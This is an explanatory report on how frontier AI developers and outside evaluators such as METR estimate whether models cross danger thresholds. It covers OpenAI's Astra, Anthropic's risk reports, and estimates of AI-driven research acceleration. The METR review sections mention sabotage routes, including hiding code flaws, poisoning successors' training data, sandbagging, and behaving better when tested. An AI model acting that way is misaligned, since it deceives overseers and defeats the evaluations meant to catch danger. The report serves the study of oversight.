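# Who should estimate the chance that a frontier AI model crosses a danger threshold

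## What is estimated, who estimates it, and how an estimate can be wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of the companies that build such models have published policies on what they will do as the models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy describes in advance a danger threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which the developer thinks stronger safeguards are necessary. Somebody then has to estimate whether a model has reached the threshold or soon will, because no instrument measures this directly. The estimate usually comes from the company that built the model and will earn money by releasing it.

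### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a biological weapons threshold that a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. For example, a biology graduate might be unable to grow and spread a pathogen with textbooks and a search engine but able to do so with the model's coaching. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly counts help only if it goes meaningfully beyond what a novice could get from the tools available in 2021.

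OpenAI has two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. For example, a Critical model told to get into an electricity company's network could find flaws that nobody knew about, write the code to exploit them and get in without further help.

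Thresholds for AI-accelerated research concern how fast AI improves. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly connected with automation. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. OpenAI's Critical level requires a larger change, either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose progress had tripled in speed because of AI would therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

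### Setting, estimating and deciding

Setting a threshold, estimating whether a model crosses it, and deciding what to do are separate acts, though people often treat them as one. OpenAI did all three for Astra, a model it released in September 2026. It had set the Critical cyber threshold well beforehand. On August 7, it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On September 3, it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The estimate concerned what Astra could do, while the decision to release it also depended on how well OpenAI thought its safeguards worked.

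The distinction matters because pressure on one act can distort another. If a "yes" brings a costly halt, the estimator has a reason to answer "no", and whoever controls the definition has a reason to change it. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

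Anthropic has loosened the connection between the estimate and what the company must do about it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic does promise to delay in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A looser rule gives the public less protection when the estimate is that a model has crossed the threshold, but it also gives the company less reason to avoid saying so.

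Experts in one survey opposed letting companies alone set thresholds and favoured panels drawn from several groups. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, reports how experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all the statements. Governments alone scored −0.42, and panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08.

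Respondents preferred accredited third parties to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.28), but state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) also had positive scores. Part of the contrast with the answers about setting thresholds comes from the wording, since only the statements about setting thresholds contained the word "solely". The survey records opinions about who should do the work and has no data on whose estimates are more accurate.

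### Who writes, reviews and signs the estimate

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Anthropic publishes its estimates every three to six months in a risk report on the size of the catastrophic risk from its models. OpenAI prepares a "Capabilities Report" on each model that its framework covers.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
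|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Internal specialists assess the risks and write the report | Staff compile the results of automated tests, with notes on how to read them |
| Review | Other employees comment, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the report and can ask for deeper research or outside opinions |
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
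| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after approval. They must approve it themselves if the argument depends heavily on risks that other developers already pose | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Outside examination | Compulsory if the model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it | If OpenAI considers it warranted and a suitable third party is available |

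Neither arrangement is structurally separate, meaning that the party with a stake does not choose, pay or overrule the estimator. OpenAI's management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. The group relies on automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, but it also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so test scores alone do not determine its conclusions.

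Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers go further. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income, and the Trust must approve them. They see the report with almost no redactions and can publish their disagreements. However, such a review is automatically required only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model crosses the AI-research threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that a model falls short, which is the more dangerous mistake, an outside review happens only if Anthropic volunteers one or the Trust requests it.

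The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs tests intended to warn it before a model reaches one. Its governance bodies then judge whether the case for releasing the model is good enough, so the final decision is again internal.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, can define catastrophic risk differently.

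### Why verbal estimates cannot be scored

These procedures mostly produce verbal judgments, and none of the phrases quoted below came with a probability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026). Its risk reports use phrases such as "very low". OpenAI's wording on whether Astra met the threshold was "cannot rule out" on August 7. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, the wording was "now believe".

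A reader might take "cannot rule out" to mean 5% or 60%. The phrase holds whether or not the model crosses the threshold, so nobody can show later that it was wrong. If "very low" means one in a thousand to the writer and one in twenty to the reader, they may disagree on whether to release the model even though they both accept the phrase.

Numbers allow a check. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events occur: of all the events given a 20% chance, about one in five should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy across a set of forecasts. For each forecast, take the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with three models:

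| Model | Forecast that it crosses | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 (crosses) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 (does not) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 (crosses) | 0.49 |

The average is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. If the same forecaster, under pressure to reassure, halved every probability to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15, the score would worsen to 0.345, although the forecast for model B would improve.

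Three forecasts are far too few to establish calibration. If "very low" means 2%, an assessor would have to make fifty such judgments to expect even one crossing, and a developer releases only a handful of frontier models a year. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who always gives the average rate will be calibrated even if they can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Brier score penalises that failure as well as miscalibration.

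### Four sources of error

Motivational bias is error that comes from the estimator's stake in the answer. It can take the form of optimism bias, where people sincerely underestimate the cost, delay or risk of their own undertakings, or strategic misrepresentation, where they deliberately shade an estimate to win approval. Both can produce the same number, but they need different remedies. Showing sincere optimists the record of similar past cases may help, but people who shade an estimate on purpose already know it is too low. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and 1.44 to the concern that companies may downplay risks.

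The bias need not always favour reassurance. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. That counts against the suspicion that a company will never report a crossing, but it is weak evidence of impartiality, because a reputation for powerful models has commercial value and the declaration came two days before the release.

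An honest estimator can still be wrong because of missing information. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Models may also do worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders have these problems too, and they usually lack the developer's internal data and daily experience with the model.

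Noise is variation in estimates that has no consistent direction. Two specialists with the same evidence and no stake in the outcome may give 10% and 40%, and one of them might give a different answer a month later. Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise, but it does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

An ambiguous threshold causes disagreement even among people who accept the same facts, because the answer can depend on how they read it. OpenAI's evidence on Astra included a complete break-out from a hardened browser and a route to full control of a hardened operating system. Whether this shows the ability to exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems" depends partly on what "many" means. Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The April change made clear that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities and not to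 the productivity of researchers. Under the July change, a model does not cross the threshold if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Having someone other than the developer make the estimate directly addresses the developer's motivational bias. It does not clarify a vague threshold, and it can add error if the new estimator has less information than the developer. Whether the change improves accuracy depends on whether the developer's bias causes more error than the new estimator's missing information.

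### When a crossing is declared and not observed

Forecasts can only be scored against an outcome. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but with danger thresholds the outcome is usually a declaration by the developer. Comparing the developer's forecasts with its later declarations therefore measures mainly whether the developer is consistent. An outsider who predicts the declaration correctly has shown an understanding of the developer, but not necessarily of the model.

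Many of the facts are also hard to observe. Nobody can ethically let novices build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so testers use safer substitutes and extrapolate. The absence of an attack proves little, because the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. For AI research, the assessor has to compare actual progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company "expects" doubled progress, so a forecast alone can count as a crossing.

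It is easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A working attack on a hardened browser demonstrates the capability, but if an attempt fails, a better tester might still succeed. Such demonstrations also make cyber thresholds easier to confirm than biological ones. Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by predicting something anyone can check, such as a model's score on a named test by a given date, but it remains unclear how well that score measures the danger.

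## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's risk reports allow an unusually direct comparison between a developer's judgments and an outside evaluator's, because METR has assessed the same claims several times. METR usually read a fuller version of the report than the public saw. An internal red team at Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, also reviews the company's safety arguments. Nobody can yet show whose judgments were most accurate, because a year without a catastrophe would be expected whether the risk was "low" or "very low". The comparison does show where the assessors disagreed and what information each had.

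### The pilot report of 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial risk report about sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model writing code for Anthropic might hide a flaw that a more dangerous future model could exploit. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It released two reviews with the report, one by the Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR.

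Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk. It also agreed with the claim about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims.

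METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of harmful "instinctual" reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still thought such reasoning unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

Two smaller disagreements concerned whether Opus 4 might be more capable than Anthropic had described, though neither changed METR's conclusion. Anthropic had found that the model often made clear errors in tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. METR thought it might reliably do hour-long software tasks if someone spent enough on each one, for example by running 1,000 attempts and taking the most common answer. Anthropic also argued that a model intent on sabotage would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less to do. METR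 replied that such a model might still pretend, to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

METR initially objected to more than the final documents show. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9. At least 11 of the original 23 issues were gone, and some of the published ones were new. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections by revising its report. Someone who reads only the final documents will see that METR mostly agrees with Anthropic, but can easily miss that METR had already changed Anthropic's argument.

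The assessors did not work independently. METR read the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the internal team's review, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell short of an earlier threshold for autonomy. It interviewed key employees, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR also had some evidence of its own from measuring the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete. But if Anthropic's tests had missed a dangerous tendency, or if its staff had answered the checklist wrongly, METR could easily have made the same mistake as the company.

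### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote a similar sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, 2026, and sent METR a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed each version separately and recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which describes the report as METR first received it. That review avoids the problem with the pilot, in which corrections made before publication hid some of the original disagreement.

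Anthropic again gave METR extensive material. According to METR (2026), this material included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the internal team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted Anthropic's tests for harmful tendencies, because Opus 4.6 might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, so it suspected that they had missed more.

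METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. An evaluator that reports weeks after a release can use such evidence, but its judgment comes too late to affect the release.

The absence of a catastrophe in those weeks would have been almost no evidence of safety. Even a model with a 10% chance per year of causing one would cause none in six weeks about 99% of the time. METR's evidence was somewhat better, because smaller incidents and surprising abilities should appear sooner and more often than catastrophes.

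### The February 2026 section on automated research

Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026 included a section on the automation of research and development. The company concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR accepted the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

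Much of the disagreement concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also counted one missing reply as a negative answer when it summarised the results.

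An invented example illustrates how much such a miscount can matter. Suppose Anthropic asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a researcher's job. Fourteen say no and one does not answer. The last column gives the largest share of all employees who could plausibly think it could, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

| Treatment of the missing reply | Result | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
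| Counted as a no | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Left out | 0 of 14 | 19% |
| The person would have said yes | 1 of 15 | 28% |

Leaving the reply out hardly changes the result, so the miscount matters less than the small sample. Even if all 15 people answered no, nearly a fifth of the staff could still disagree. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not help if employees as a group misjudge what the model can do.

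Anthropic's argument considered the danger that a model would automate research completely. METR's more basic objection was that AI could also speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. Within six months, the size of that speed-up had become the main question.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had relied solely on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. METR's review therefore didn't change the conclusion about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. The review matters more for judging how reliable Anthropic's next estimate will be, because a method that gives a correct answer from weak evidence may fail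 when the answer is less obvious.

Readers could not have settled the question from the public report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

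### What counts as doubled progress

One way to cross Anthropic's AI-research threshold is through what the company calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic considers this to have happened if three conditions hold. The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering rather than to causes such as more staff or computing power. Still greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

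The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected without significant contributions from AI and the fastest pace it has actually sustained without them over at least three generations of models. Suppose that, without those contributions, Anthropic would have expected an index of AI capabilities to rise by 10 points this year, and that the fastest sustained rise was 12 points a year. The index would then have to rise by 24 points a year, because a rise of 20 would double only the expected pace.

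This definition is more precise than most danger thresholds, but it leaves the assessor several decisions. The assessor has to decide when AI's contributions became significant, which determines the years in the baseline, and how far ahead to look, which the word "expect" does not specify. The two conditions also set different standards of proof. Progress must double, or the company must expect it to, but it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

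### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Such labels are hard to compare between assessors. Anthropic was now treating "low" and "very low" as different levels, but METR's review of the 2025 pilot had used both for the same sabotage risk, "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment.

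Anthropic said it had not crossed the research acceleration threshold, but the technology news site SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the wording of the public report with that of the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

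METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures in the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and no available method measures the pace of AI progress that precisely. "Less than two" could also describe an acceleration of 1.2, which would mean that the company was far from its threshold.

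METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a developer reaches it before the risk becomes high.

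METR's disagreement came almost twelve weeks after the August report. When a report gets a formal external review, Anthropic's policy asks for public comments within 30 days, but the company's own conclusion meant that the August report did not need such a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review but had not, and recommended that it at least do so next time.

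### METR's assessment of October 2026

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it checked Anthropic's argument and made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

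Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

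The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or of assumptions about the tests. When METR varied its analysis, for example by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa adds that, according to METR, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore could not show which estimate was best.

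When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the result. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, whereas the threshold requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI.

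Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. As newer data became available, the published estimate rose from at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later document for a Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9. Some researchers outside the company had expected far less acceleration.

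METR also estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the answer.

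In informal polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a 12-fold increase in the speed of individual work is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

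Cotra first argues that AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, but that progress also depends on how fast a company adds computing power. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times the normal pace, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

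Second, finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of their product. To triple the output with the same computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. A range of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore becomes 4 to 9 for work. Cotra raises this to about 10 because later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones.

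The result is close to the employees' 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra chose the equal weights for simplicity and says the real figure could be substantially higher or lower. Her calculation is more useful as a warning against treating a poll about personal productivity as a measure of progress. She also concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

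### How likely was it that progress had doubled?

METR's interval allows a rough calculation of the probability that acceleration exceeded 2. METR did not publish this probability, so the calculation below is an illustration and not METR's own estimate. It uses a lognormal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios because it treats a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size.

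The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is (1.030 − 0.405) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.159. The logarithms of the median, 1.9, and of 2 are 0.642 and 0.693, so 2 lies (0.693 − 0.642) ÷ 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above the median. The chance of exceeding 2 is then about 37%.

However, the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale is 2.05 (the square root of 1.5 × 2.8), not 1.9. A curve centred on 2.05 gives a chance of about 56%. The table applies the same spread to two other figures from the case.

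| Median | Origin of the figure | Chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | October estimate with all developers' models | 1% |
| 1.90 | Main October estimate | 37% |
| 1.97 | Indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 46% |
| 2.05 | Midpoint of the October interval | 56% |

The same interval can therefore support either "probably not yet" or "probably yes", depending on where one centres the curve. The choice of models to include matters far more, since it can make a doubling look almost impossible. A real estimate would need a wider spread to allow for such choices, which would bring most of these figures closer to 50%.

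The calculation covers only the observed pace and leaves out what Anthropic expected to happen next, which turned out to be decisive. Multiplying the chances above by 0.8 would be a mistake, because METR's figure of 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not the probability that AI caused it.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic added that it had not concluded that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to a report for the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*).

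Eight days later, in a second amendment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It gave its overall pace of progress and its expectations about future models as the reasons, and not anything it had already seen in current ones. METR had published its two documents between the filings. Their timing suggests that they may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already reviewing the question when they appeared.

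On November 9, the day before the second amendment, Anthropic had published a system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its abilities and safety. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

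In its table of planned measures, Anthropic promises external review of its risk reports when a developer reaches the AI-research threshold. But the rule that makes such a review compulsory applies only when Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Read literally, that rule would let Anthropic declare that it had met the threshold as a company and still publish a redacted report without a compulsory review, as long as it did not conclude that any particular model in the report had crossed.

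The November decision also casts doubt on the one in August. The policy already included the word "expect" in August, when Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. If expectations about future models counted then as they did in November, Anthropic's statement that the observed factor was not yet 2 was not enough to determine whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's published statements do not include the pace it expected in August, so it is unclear whether considering that pace would have changed its answer.

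### Did Anthropic's stake affect its estimate?

A company's stake can distort its estimate or how it describes that estimate in public. In this case there is more evidence that it distorted the public description. Anthropic's private central estimate in August was just below 2. By the end of October, after eleven weeks of work, METR's main calculation gave 1.9, and most of its team favoured a figure of about 2. The estimates are close partly because METR used Anthropic's data, but METR chose its own methods and had no reason to protect the company's figure.

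The larger difference was between Anthropic's private and public wording. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep some numbers confidential, and its belief that the estimate was more likely too high supports "less than 2" as a best guess. But it could have told the public that a value above 2 was plausible without revealing anything about its methods. Leaving this out made Anthropic sound more certain than it was that the value was below 2, the result that avoided a compulsory review.

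Other facts count against the idea that Anthropic was trying to hide a crossing. It gave METR's staff access from August 12, around when it published the report, and let them see the private version. It also allowed METR to publish its criticism of the public wording. In the same report, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment.

The November filings are harder to interpret, because Anthropic had financial reasons both for and against declaring the threshold met. A week after the declaration, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Rapid progress might attract investors, but the prospect of new safety restrictions might put them off. Companies can also be sued if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so Anthropic had a reason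 for candour apart from its safety policy.

The miscounted survey reply in February is weaker evidence of bias. If a negative answer meant that the model was not capable enough, the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but a single clerical error could have favoured either conclusion. The more serious problem was that Anthropic drew a confident conclusion from weak evidence. A company can do this because it wants a reassuring answer or because it does not notice that the evidence is weak. METR's review was useful in either case because it identified the problem without establishing the cause.

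### Access, redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to make its October estimate, and Anthropic set limits on that cooperation. The company could refuse individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive access to them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point.

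The more important limit was on what METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

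Anthropic had removed much less in 2025. METR found that the redactions to the pilot report were relatively small and struck a reasonable balance, and that publishing the missing details would have brought little benefit or done harm. It identified only a few of the missing details as important to its assessment, such as an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. But in the October 2026 study, the missing evidence was central, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

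The right to redact does not always lead to redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR under stricter terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review. The review was published without redactions and with no change to its conclusions. But it was also less revealing, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR's other team received.

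Anthropic said the October redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

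There is a safety argument for this position as well as a commercial one. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods that speed it up could increase the danger. This argument is stronger for technical details than for summary figures, such as the estimated overall pace of algorithmic progress. The company that benefits from secrecy also decided which information fell into each category. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

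METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but it still has a stake. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White described the missing information as highly commercially sensitive and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted evidence. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

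## Biological-weapons thresholds: what developers and their internal red teams concluded

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards against biological misuse, although neither had concluded that its model had crossed its biological threshold. A company that only wanted to find its models harmless would not have done this. Outside specialists ran some of the tests, but the companies chose them, interpreted the results and made the decisions.

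### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next leading model would have stronger safeguards, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start improving them through use.

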